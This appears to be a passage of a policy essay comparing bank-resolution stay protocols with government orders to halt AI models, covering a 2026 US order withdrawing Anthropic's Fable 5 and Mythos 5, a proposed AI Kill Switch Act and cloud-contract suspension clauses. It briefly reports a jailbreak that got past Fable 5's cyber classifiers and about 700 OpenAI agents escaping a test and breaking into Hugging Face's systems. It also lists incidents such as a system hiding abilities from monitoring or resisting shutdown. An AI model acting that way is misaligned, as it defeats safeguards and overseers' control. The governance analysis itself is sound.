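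ISDA objected to more than the length of the proposed suspension. While it lasted, the bank would not have had to pay or post collateral, and the counterparty would have lost the right to close out for non-payment, which Key Attribute 4.3 preserves. ISDA thought signatories could reasonably treat this as grounds for opting out.

It also warned that a firm that opted out would no longer have to recognise the EU bank's stay, although the EU bank would still have to recognise the firm's. Firms could opt out for only some EU banks, and at any time after the law changed. They would have had most reason to do so for the weakest banks, just when those banks got into trouble. ISDA was lobbying against the proposal and had an interest in making the consequences sound serious, but its reading of the clause is convincing because the clause names the length of a stay and the parties' obligations during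 it as grounds for opting out.

The EU's 2019 directive contained a much shorter suspension before resolution, which ends with the business day after the authority announces it. Under the protocol, a legislature that goes too far risks losing foreign recognition without any lawsuit like the one over Heta. But a right to opt out at any time is dangerous in an emergency arrangement. If a halt-recognition clause included one, a compute provider could use it when it saw an order coming.

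### Why investment funds would not sign

Fund managers helped to draft the protocols but refused to sign voluntarily, mainly because they have a fiduciary duty to the investors on whose behalf they hold contracts. Giving up a valuable termination right for nothing could breach that duty. ISDA's *Resolution Protocol* acknowledged that the managers were right, and reported that regulators had accepted the argument. SIFMA, an American association of securities firms and asset managers, thanked regulators for taking these duties into account by phasing in the requirements for end-users.

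Funds also had a commercial reason not to sign. Geen and colleagues noted that many thought signing undesirable, particularly while few others had done so. A fund that waits while others close out may find, when the stay ends, that the best replacement trades are gone and the bank is weaker. Each fund therefore has reason to delay signing until the rest are bound, even if all of them would be better off with a general stay.

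They stood to lose the parent's guarantee, among other things. In a comment on related American proposals, the Managed Funds Association (2016), which represents hedge funds, objected to a ban on holding companies trading such contracts with outsiders only insofar as it would also stop them from guaranteeing their subsidiaries' obligations.

Other objections concerned the regulators' authority. In November 2014 the association and five others, including groups for life insurers, institutional investors and commodity traders, wrote to the FSB. According to FindKnowDo's *Trade Associations Submit Letter to FSB Opposing Stay of Swap Termination Rights*, they complained that regulators were using banking rules to amend the US Bankruptcy Code, "compelling customers and investors to waive important rights". They also said the FSB had reversed the normal order of rulemaking by settling the protocol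 with a small group before any regulator proposed a rule for public comment. The Managed Funds Association's *MFA Early Termination White Paper* (2015) argued that the FSB and the bank regulators had no mandate from public policymakers for the stays.

ISDA denied that Section 2 extended US bankruptcy law. It argued that counterparties keep the right to close out when the company they trade with goes bankrupt, and that the Code neither limits cross-defaults nor requires contracts to include them. This is legally correct, since the safe harbours protect whatever termination rights a contract contains without requiring any particular rights. In practice, though, the funds' objection had merit, because Congress had chosen to let swap counterparties terminate their contracts immediately, and regulators were about to remove much of that freedom by telling banks which contracts they could sign.

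The complaint about the order of events is harder to answer, because officials and dealers had agreed on a text before the funds had a formal chance to object, although fund managers had sat on the working group. A rule largely removes the fiduciary problem, because a manager who can trade with the large banks only on the new terms gives up the right in exchange for keeping access to those banks.

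### Rules that bound the banks

Regulators therefore put the duty on the banks, which they already supervised, and left the funds to accept the new terms or find another dealer. Governments may or may not have comparable leverage over compute providers.

The United Kingdom was early to act. In November 2015 the PRA adopted a rule requiring British banks and their subsidiaries to obtain their counterparties' agreement to the stays in the Banking Act. The rule covered financial contracts not governed by the law of an EU or similar European country. According to ISDA, the deadline was 1 June 2016 for contracts with banks and similar firms and 1 January 2017 for the rest.

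In 2016 ISDA published a different text for these rules, the Resolution Stay Jurisdictional Modular Protocol. It has a separate module for each country, so a fund can accept the British stay without accepting the Japanese one. ISDA published the British module in May 2016, the German one in June, the Japanese and Swiss ones in 2017, and the French and Italian ones in 2018. In the EU, Article 71a of the amended BRRD requires banks to include such terms. A single module replaced the German, French and Italian ones in September 2021. Hong Kong's module followed the same month and Canada's in July 2022.

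The American rules are the most extensive. The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, each issued a rule on qualified financial contracts, a category that includes swaps, repos, securities loans and commodity contracts. The rules cover almost all subsidiaries of American G-SIBs worldwide, and the American branches and subsidiaries of foreign G-SIBs. ISDA's 2018 U.S. Resolution Stay Protocol is the standard way to comply. It resembles the 2015 version but covers only the six approved regimes and binds a counterparty only when a regulated bank or one of its affiliates fails.

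The rules also reach old contracts. Suppose an insurance group has forty swaps from before 2019 with a bank's London subsidiary, and in March 2019 another company in the insurance group agrees a repo with the same bank in New York. According to ISDA, any new qualified financial contract between the two groups, even an exempt one, obliges the bank to bring the existing contracts into compliance. If the insurer refused to amend them, it would have to stop all such trading with every regulated company in the banking group.

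A counterparty can negotiate its own amendment instead of signing the protocol, which lets it choose which banking groups to deal with and accept only the American resolution regimes. But it gets weaker protection when a guarantor fails, because the regulators reserved the better terms for counterparties that sign with all regulated banks at once. This discourages a fund from agreeing only with the banks it considers safest.

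Firms that signed because of regulation have fewer ways out than the banks that signed voluntarily. The modular protocol has no opt-out clause, and under the 2018 protocol a firm can opt out only if its contracts still satisfy the American rules. If firms could leave whenever a stay became inconvenient, the banks would breach the rules that apply to them.

The rules exclude trades to which a clearing house is a party, and the 2015 protocol does not apply where it would break a clearing house's rules. Geen and colleagues pointed out that many clearing houses have broad discretion to terminate a failing member's trades. Clearing worked well for Lehman's interest rate swaps, but a clearing house that closed out a bank in resolution could undo much of the stay's protection.

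### From Lehman to compliance

The following dates show how long the arrangement took. The last column counts from LBHI's bankruptcy filing.

| Date | Step | Years since Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Authorities write to ISDA | 5.1 |
| January 2015 | Stays take effect between the first 18 banks | 6.3 |
| June 2016 | UK rule applies to contracts with banks and similar firms | 7.7 |
| January 2017 | UK rule applies to other counterparties | 8.3 |
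| January 2019 | US rules apply to contracts between regulated banks | 10.3 |
| July 2019 | US rules apply to most other financial firms | 10.8 |
| January 2020 | US rules apply to everyone else, including small banks and non-financial companies | 11.3 |
| July 2022 | ISDA publishes its Canadian module | 13.9 |

Drafting was the fastest part. Within about a year of the letter, ISDA had a text that 18 banks would sign, but American rules took more than five further years to cover the rest of the market. Much of the delay came before the letter, while governments agreed on the Key Attributes and passed the laws that created the stays. Those laws had to come first because a contract cannot recognise a foreign power that does not yet exist.

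In 2015 Geen and colleagues noted that nobody had tested the new regimes in an actual resolution. They also warned that a stay cannot force anyone to make new trades with a failing bank, so it does not guarantee that the bank will survive.

The protocols came closest to being tested in March 2023 with Credit Suisse, one of the first 18 signatories. FINMA's plan to resolve only the parent company would have given counterparties of its subsidiaries reason to use any cross-default rights they had, which the protocol was meant to restrain. But because of the merger with UBS, the bank never entered resolution and no stay began. Silicon Valley Bank, which the FDIC took over nine days earlier, was not a G-SIB, and the American rules on contract stays did not apply to it. The protocols had changed the contracts by then, but it is still unknown whether thousands of counterparties would have kept to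 the new terms on the Monday morning after a resolution.

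## The June 2026 US order against two Anthropic models

The stay protocols took years to put in place, but in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic, an American company, withdraw two AI models from customers worldwide in under five hours. It did so without a treaty, recognition statute or contract clause.

### From release to withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive work.

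Anthropic describes the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") could be dangerous. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models through its cloud, found a jailbreak. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

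Accounts differ on how long Anthropic had to respond. A source at the company told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Politico reported, according to the Korean outlet Digital Today, that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw the models itself within 24 hours and that Anthropic refused. The two accounts may describe different calls.

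Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy and reported, in an account carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), that Anthropic would need a licence, "until further notice", to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

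The ban extended to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The law firm Baker McKenzie explained that the "deemed export" provisions in US export rules restrict foreign nationals' access to controlled technology even on American soil. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models remained available.

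### Anthropic's objections and the legal basis

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed it the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the reported jailbreak as narrow, essentially a request for the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company said the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

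Anthropic later tested other models on the one flaw for which Fable had also written code showing how to exploit it. Every model tested could do the same, including Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but one outside expert agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic gave it to her, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

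Officials disagreed. One told Axios that other models did not threaten national security because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic's tests don't fully answer the national security concern, because they show only what one jailbreak exposed, and a better one might expose more in a stronger model.

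Lutnick issued the order through an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that particular exports need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China, but never on this scale. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited a statutory power to control emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule on goods and technology that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

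Mayer Brown doubts that these powers extend so far. The department had previously controlled model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, but never a model as such. Between 2009 and 2014 it issued three advisory opinions that using cloud software remotely, without receiving the technology itself, is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have that power. Nobody had previously used a country-specific rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

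Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside (The Next Web, 2026). The company used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, according to Mayer Brown. Its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that it dropped the case once access returned. As a result, no judge decided whether the order was lawful.

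### A staged return

Access came back in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes as finding "significant progress" in Anthropic's work with the government. The letter allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, which were American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The letter did not lift the restrictions on Fable 5.

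Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 30 June Lutnick announced that the department had withdrawn the controls on both models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

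The controls lasted 18 days. The published accounts of the first letter include no conditions for lifting them, so Anthropic and the department worked those out while the controls were in force.

### Why the order worked abroad

No foreign court or authority had to act for the order to be effective. Anthropic is an American company, so the US government could punish it at home. Its ordinary customers had no copy of either model and sent their requests to Anthropic or to American cloud companies that offer its models. To cut off a user in Tokyo, Anthropic only had to stop responding. Even if a request from Germany ran on processors in Frankfurt, an American company still controlled access to the model.

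A stay in a bank resolution, by contrast, works only if firms abroad refrain from closing out their contracts or a court there enforces the stay. A foreign customer of Fable 5 could take no comparable step against the order and could at most sue for breach of contract afterwards.

Contracts offered little protection either. Chavez (2026) argues in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that an American provider must obey a US government order to cut off service, whatever it has promised its customers. Some providers have pledged to contest such orders, but he thinks this can only delay a cutoff.

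Chavez also describes a banking case in which control over an essential service had the same effect. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank, which would have cut it off from the dollar system. The next day MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure. MBaer could not wait for a final American decision, so Switzerland did not have to recognise one.

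The method fails where the US government has no such control. Suppose a French company has trained its own model and runs it in a French data centre for customers in Europe. The Commerce Department can write to the company but can't punish it in France, and no American firm controls users' access to the model. The department could hurt the company over time by stopping future sales of American chips or software, which Chavez points out even European-owned services often depend on. But processors already installed would normally keep running, at least until they needed parts or updates that only an American supplier could provide.

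An order aimed at one developer removes that developer's product, but the capability that worried the officials may still be available in another developer's. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, is a partial example. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone could still have used it to find and exploit the flaws described in Amazon's report while Fable 5 was unavailable, and Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did not prevent this.

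### Reactions in allied countries

*Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that Keir Starmer's government had lobbied for an exemption and that Washington's answer was "zero chance". Al Carns, a British MP who had resigned as armed forces minister that week, said that British researchers had been studying the model, companies testing it and hospitals piloting it. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation dependent on others for its technology can be disconnected overnight. Both men's comments appear in Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*, a Romanian summary of reactions collected by Euronews.

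A European Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Researchers saw the episode as a warning but disagreed about what Europe should do. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete with models like Fable 5. He preferred to secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

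G7 leaders reportedly discussed a "trusted partners" channel to restore access for approved allies and firms. Chavez wants the United States to go further and bind itself to rules that limit the reasons for cutting off allies and require notice in ordinary cases. He would also require the government to choose the narrowest restriction that works when the concern is about a model rather than a particular user. The allies mainly wanted to keep their access, and nobody in these accounts asked Washington for help in carrying out the halt.

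Recognition of a foreign bank resolution depends on treating creditors equally whatever their nationality, but Lutnick defined his order by nationality. In practice Americans and foreigners lost access together, though the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American. The published accounts don't mention any consultation with allied governments beforehand. An ally with a statute on AI halt orders modelled on the EU's bank resolution rules would have had good grounds to refuse recognition.

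### The AI Kill Switch Act

The government used export controls partly because it had no law written for the purpose. The main proposal to create one is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. The table compares it with the June order.

| | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
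| Against whom | Anthropic | Companies that offer others an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, and that earned at least $500 million from it the year before |
| Grounds | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | A serious incident that has already happened |
| Measures | Licence required for access by any foreign national | Stop the system running, cut off some or all users, or shut it down |
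| Review | One customer's lawsuit, later dropped | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, then a federal appeals court |
| Penalty | Criminal and civil | Up to $20 million a day |
| Foreign compute | Only through Anthropic's own control of access | No duty on compute providers anywhere |

Four kinds of event would count as a serious incident under the act: interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, the system hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring, a loss of control, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The jailbreak of Fable 5 was none of these, so the Secretary could not have used the act to order the June withdrawal. Export controls, by contrast, allowed officials to act on a risk before any harm occurred.

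The bill also excludes events during structured testing. In July some 700 OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could argue that this happened in testing, but the government could reply that the bill's definition of testing requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The bill would also apply only to a company that makes the system available to others, so it would not cover models that a developer uses only internally.

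A company would have to obey an order while challenging it. If the Secretary did not answer its petition within five days, the petition would fail automatically. The company would have 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. If it defied an order for 18 days, which is how long the June controls lasted, it could owe up to $360 million. The bill provides no compensation for customers cut off by a mistaken order, although compensation is the main protection for creditors in bank resolution.

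The bill's definition of a covered company is not limited to American firms, but the bill creates no new means of enforcing an order abroad. The Secretary could investigate outside the United States only "consistent with applicable law". If an American developer lost control of a system on rented processors in Norway, or if thieves were running a stolen copy there, the bill would give the Secretary no power to order the Norwegian data centre to do anything.

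Congress had not passed the bill by early October 2026. Other proposals include an AI Emergency Button Act and a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders was reportedly planning in September. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes the Sanders bill as a ban on developing superintelligence and a broader pause in AI development.

### The British objection

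In the United Kingdom, supporters of a halt power proposed amendments to add one to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential and digital services. The government rejected the amendments, arguing that a domestic halt does little if the system remains available elsewhere.

The objection is sound for the leading American models. A British order to halt Fable 5 might have ended access from British addresses, but Anthropic could have kept running the model for everyone else. The US government could stop it everywhere because the developer was American, and few other governments are in that position.

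But the same objection applied to stays on bank contracts, and the British authorities still adopted them at home before extending them abroad by contract. As in banking, a country also needs domestic powers to help others. If the United States asked for help with a copy of an American model on British servers, British officials could only ask the data centre to cooperate unless they had the power to order the model shut down.

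### Perez's survey of stopping rules

Few countries have gone much further. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study from Bar-Ilan University in Israel, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could resume. Perez finds that current provisions almost entirely neglect resumption, which for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 happened in stages and depended on new safeguards and testing.

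Even the binding rules often don't cover an official's power to order a halt. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be capable of interruption through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The developer must build this function, but the requirement doesn't specify what a foreign data centre should do if the developer refuses to use it. Perez notes that American state laws on AI mostly require reporting, assessment or disclosure. The June 2026 federal executive order on AI expressly does not authorise compulsory approval of new models.

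Perez also examined about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. Two language models from different laboratories classified them under rules fixed in advance, and 1,213 remained in the final set. In roughly 80 percent of these, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, Perez found that cases of informational, economic and societal harm mostly lacked legal authority or an institution able to act. Cases involving physical harm or agentic systems, which carry out tasks on their own, mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system.

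These results depend on the quality of the incident reports and the models' judgment. If they are right, legal recognition would help least with the systems that governments have most reason to worry about. A foreign court can recognize a halt order against an AI agent, but the order achieves nothing if no one can find and disconnect every copy.

Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at each place where someone could halt it, and emergency powers for governments over the infrastructure on which AI runs. Governments could then order a cloud company to act when the developer could not or would not, which the AI Kill Switch Act would not allow. To stop a system in a foreign company's data centre abroad, a government would still need the host country's help or a recognition clause in a contract.

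## What cloud and compute contracts already say about government orders

Amazon and Google both reserve the right to cut off a cloud customer to comply with the law. CoreWeave, an American company that rents processors to AI developers, has similar rights in its contracts with OpenAI and Meta. None of these contracts requires the provider to obey a foreign authority that has no power over it. A halt-recognition clause would add that obligation. But the wording of the existing contracts determines which foreign orders a provider can safely obey today, and who bears the cost if it does.

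### Standard cloud terms

Customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, accept a standard agreement when they open an account. The June 2026 version lets AWS end the contract immediately "in order to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities" (AWS, 2026). The agreement does not define a governmental entity or require that a request be binding, so the clause, read literally, covers a letter from any ministry in the world. The agreement protects customers' data more firmly than their service, since AWS may give data to a government only if the law or a "binding order" makes this necessary.

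AWS may also suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably decides that the customer's use could expose AWS, an affiliate or a third party to liability. A threat by the Japanese government to fine AWS's Japanese subsidiary over a model running in Ohio would probably be enough to permit suspension.

Another term comes close to recognising foreign orders, though only American ones. A company in Munich contracts with AWS's Luxembourg subsidiary under Luxembourg law, but both sides promise to comply with applicable export controls, including those "that apply to a U.S. company, such as the Export Administration Regulations". If the US government used export controls against a model running on AWS in Frankfurt, as it did against Anthropic's models in June 2026, AWS could answer a lawsuit by pointing out that the Munich company had accepted these rules. The company could still argue that the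 order exceeded the government's powers and was therefore not "applicable".

Google Cloud may suspend a customer immediately if it "reasonably believes that immediate Suspension is required to comply with any applicable law", and may terminate the contract on a similar belief. An American order addressed to Google plainly meets this test, and a British order to a British Google company probably does for services in Britain. An order from a government with no power over any Google company probably does not, because that government's law would not apply. Google would only have to show that it had reason to think the order was lawful, which matters in an emergency, when nobody has time to test an order in court.

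A customer who sued either company would usually recover little. Both generally cap damages at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and AWS excludes liability for the unavailability of its services. For customers in the EU, AWS's limits do not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Such a customer might argue that a deliberate cutoff at a foreign government's informal request was wilful misconduct, but AWS could reply that the contract expressly allowed it.

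AWS and Google can both change their standard terms without negotiating. AWS only has to post a revised version, which customers accept by continuing to use the service. Google's material changes generally take effect after 30 days, or immediately if the law requires them. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, from a website that tracks companies' terms, lists a newer AWS agreement dated 14 August 2026, with the same right to suspend for material breach. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that Google changed its terms in early September to widen its rights to bill and suspend customers who act in bad faith or avoid fees.

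The contracts' governing law varies more than their wording. AWS applies Luxembourg law to customers in most of Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Japanese or Indian law to customers in those countries. Washington State law covers customers in South Korea, Singapore and every country without a listed AWS company. Google applies California law by default. Courts in different countries could therefore read the same AWS clause differently, and in many countries AWS requires arbitration. In several of these, including India and Mexico, the parties must keep even the existence of a case confidential. Cloud customers may therefore never learn how an arbitrator read "requests of governmental entities", whereas Lehman's counterparties could read published English and American judgments on the flip clause.

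### Contracts for reserved processors

Developers of large models usually reserve processors through negotiated multi-year contracts. OpenAI signed a five-year contract with CoreWeave worth nearly $12 billion in March 2025 and later agreed to pay up to $4 billion more through 2029, according to Fortune. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Inks $14 Billion Meta Deal, Highlighting AI Demand* (2025) put a Meta order at up to $14.2 billion. CoreWeave's SEC filings include contracts with both customers, with some figures blacked out.

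CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, bars CoreWeave from suspending service except for listed reasons, two of which concern governments. CoreWeave may suspend service if a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction expressly requires it. It may also do so to comply with a legally binding demand from a regulator with "oversight authority over CoreWeave or its Affiliates".

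The reference to affiliates brings in some foreign regulators. If CoreWeave had a Norwegian subsidiary, a binding demand from the subsidiary's regulator would qualify. But CoreWeave may suspend service only as far and for as long as it must, so an order about servers in Norway would not justify switching off servers in Texas. A demand from a regulator in a country where CoreWeave has no affiliate would not qualify. An order addressed only to the developer, as the June order was, would not qualify either, because it would not require CoreWeave to do anything.

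Other terms make it hard for CoreWeave to stop on its own judgment. If OpenAI uses the servers unlawfully, CoreWeave may not terminate the contract for that reason and can only seek compensation for claims that others bring against CoreWeave. Even after a valid termination, CoreWeave must normally keep providing the service for a transition period, whose length is secret. It must also give OpenAI all the information it has about the cause of a suspension and, if the cause is a law enforcement order, help OpenAI challenge the order. If OpenAI defied a halt order addressed to it alone, CoreWeave would have no clear contractual right to switch off the servers.

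CoreWeave may look at what OpenAI keeps on the servers only to comply with the law or a binding official demand, and must give notice first, so it wouldn't normally know which models OpenAI is running. If an order named only a model, CoreWeave would have to inspect the servers, rely on what OpenAI told it, or switch everything off.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, gives the provider much more freedom. CoreWeave may, at its sole discretion, limit or suspend the service when a "judicial or other governmental demand or order" requires it. The clause does not specify which governments count, so a foreign order should qualify if it legally binds CoreWeave. Where the law allows, CoreWeave must warn Meta so that Meta can seek a court's protection before the suspension. New York law and courts govern both contracts, so a New York judge would decide whether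 a foreign order "requires" an American company to act.

| Contract | When the provider may stop | Does a foreign order count? | Fees during a stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, June 2026 | To comply with the law or a government's request | On its face, from any country | AWS may keep billing during a suspension |
| Google Cloud | When Google reasonably believes applicable law requires it | Probably only if that country's law applies to Google | Customer cannot cancel fees already owed |
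| CoreWeave and Meta, 2023 | Governmental demand or order that requires it | Yes, if it binds CoreWeave | Relief for force majeure only after a period that CoreWeave blacked out |
| CoreWeave and OpenAI, 2025 | Express law enforcement order, or binding demand from a regulator of CoreWeave or an affiliate | Yes, if it binds CoreWeave or, for regulators, an affiliate | Cancelled, unless OpenAI's breach alone caused the stoppage |

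All four contracts allow the provider to stop, but none requires it to do so at a foreign authority's request. If the provider obeys, it has a defence against the customer, much as a bank can rely on a bail-in clause against a bondholder. If the provider prefers to keep the system running, the foreign authority has no contractual way to stop it. AWS and Google also state that their agreements generally give no rights to third parties, so an authority could not sue on a promise to stop even if the provider had made one.

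Force majeure clauses, which excuse a party from performing because of events outside its control, lead to a similar result. AWS lists "acts or orders of government" among these events, and both CoreWeave contracts use similar words. Google's list doesn't mention governments, but it is not exhaustive. The clause in the OpenAI contract covers only unforeseeable events that the party cannot reasonably get around. A provider would struggle to use that clause if a legislature had announced the halt power years earlier, or if the provider could lawfully move the work to another country.

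Its published text has no separate change-in-law clause, a common term in long contracts that settles who pays when a new statute makes performance more expensive or illegal. AWS and Google instead reserve the right to change or withdraw services without the usual twelve months' notice when the law requires it.

Lawful termination might also destroy evidence. AWS normally leaves a former customer's data in place for 30 days, but it does not promise to do so when it terminates the contract because of a government request. Officials who wanted to examine a halted model would need a separate order to preserve it.

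### Loans that depend on the customer's payments

A long-term contract also lets a provider borrow the money to build. The provider often creates a subsidiary that buys the processors, holds the customer contract and takes out the loan. Lenders take the processors, the contract and the subsidiary's shares as security, and the customer's fees repay the loan. The Meta contract allows for this structure. Either party needs the other's consent to transfer the contract, but Meta may not refuse a transfer to a CoreWeave affiliate that has passed Meta's vendor checks if the purpose is to finance an order. The OpenAI contract allows CoreWeave to tell its institutional lenders about the agreement.

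Lenders want predictable payments. If CoreWeave terminates the Meta contract for cause, Meta owes the remaining fees on every order, less what CoreWeave earns by selling or re-renting the reserved servers. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) reported that another agreement requires Nvidia to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity through 2032.

A halt order would interrupt these payments. Imagine a developer that pays $30 million a month for a cluster of processors. The provider spends $5 million of this on running costs and $20 million on its loan. A government then shuts the cluster for 18 days of a 30-day month, as long as the US controls on Anthropic's models lasted. Under terms like OpenAI's, the developer owes nothing for those days:

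fees received = $30 million × 12/30 = $12 million

shortfall = $5 million + $20 million − $12 million = $13 million

This interruption costs the provider more than two and a half months of its usual $5 million monthly surplus. If the stoppage counts as force majeure and lasts 30 consecutive days, OpenAI may end the affected order and recover unused prepayments. The lenders would then have a claim on processors but not the income meant to repay their loans. The June government order had no end date, so lenders facing a similar one could not know on the first day whether it would last 30 days.

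A cloud provider that missed a loan payment would usually be in default, and losing its main customer could also count as a default. Lenders could then demand early repayment or seize the processors, and cross-default clauses could put the provider's other loans in default too. The ISDA protocols restrict such clauses in trades with the largest banks, but they don't cover data-centre loans.

How far the damage would spread depends on the order. If a government halted one developer's model, the provider could rent the processors to someone else while demand remained strong, and an arrangement like Nvidia's would help. If it halted a whole class of models, many customers would disappear at once. Nvidia's commitment might not help either if the order required the processors to stay off.

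The developer, as the customer, could agree to keep paying during a halt, which would protect the lenders but leave the developer with large bills and possibly no product to sell. Lenders would probably insist on settling the question of payment before they accepted a halt-recognition clause, since loan agreements often restrict changes to the contract that secures the loan. Many of these agreements already include a bail-in clause for European and British banks, so the finance industry is used to recognising foreign emergency orders, though not ones that cut off a borrower's income.

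### Cloud services for a bank in resolution

Bank regulators have already changed cloud contracts, but to keep services running rather than to stop them. A bank cannot reopen on Monday if its cloud company switched off its payment systems over the weekend. Under Key Attribute 11.7, banks' essential service contracts should continue through resolution. Suppliers should not be able to terminate them because of the resolution, and the contracts should be transferable to a bridge bank or a buyer.

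Standard cloud terms do not meet this requirement. AWS may suspend a customer that becomes the subject of a bankruptcy, reorganisation or similar proceeding. Google may terminate if the customer enters insolvency proceedings that last more than 90 days. Both CoreWeave contracts allow termination when the other party enters insolvency or receivership.

EU law bars a supplier from ending a contract with a bank merely because the bank has entered resolution, as long as the bank keeps paying and meeting its other main obligations. Since a foreign court might not apply that law, EU authorities expect banks to write the same protection into their important service contracts. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, also requires banks' contracts with technology suppliers to oblige the suppliers to cooperate with resolution authorities. In the United Kingdom,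 the Prudential Regulation Authority's rules on operational continuity require similar protection for critical services.

Cloud companies have responded with separate terms for financial-services customers, under which they keep serving a bank in resolution. As with the stay on derivatives, the supplier gives up a right to terminate the contract but is still paid. It is harder to persuade providers to accept a halt order because it stops their income.

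The continuity terms would not normally prevent a provider from obeying a halt order. They bar the provider from stopping service because a bank is in resolution, but an order from an authority with power over the provider is a separate reason to stop. An order could still endanger a bank if the provider could not carry it out selectively. A provider that had to shut down a whole data centre to stop one model might also cut off a bank that its resolution authority was trying to save.

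### Promises to resist a suspension

By contrast, Microsoft promised European governments in April 2025 that if "any government anywhere in the world" ordered it to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest such a measure using all legal avenues available". It also promised to write this into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, binding the parent company and all its subsidiaries.

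Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced the commitments at an Atlantic Council event in Brussels and called such an order "exceedingly unlikely". To support the promise, Microsoft cited its record in court, including four lawsuits against the US government under President Obama. It also promised a European board to oversee its data centres in Europe. A year later its executives called the commitments "our North Star", according to ITPro's *Microsoft pats itself on the back over European commitments*.

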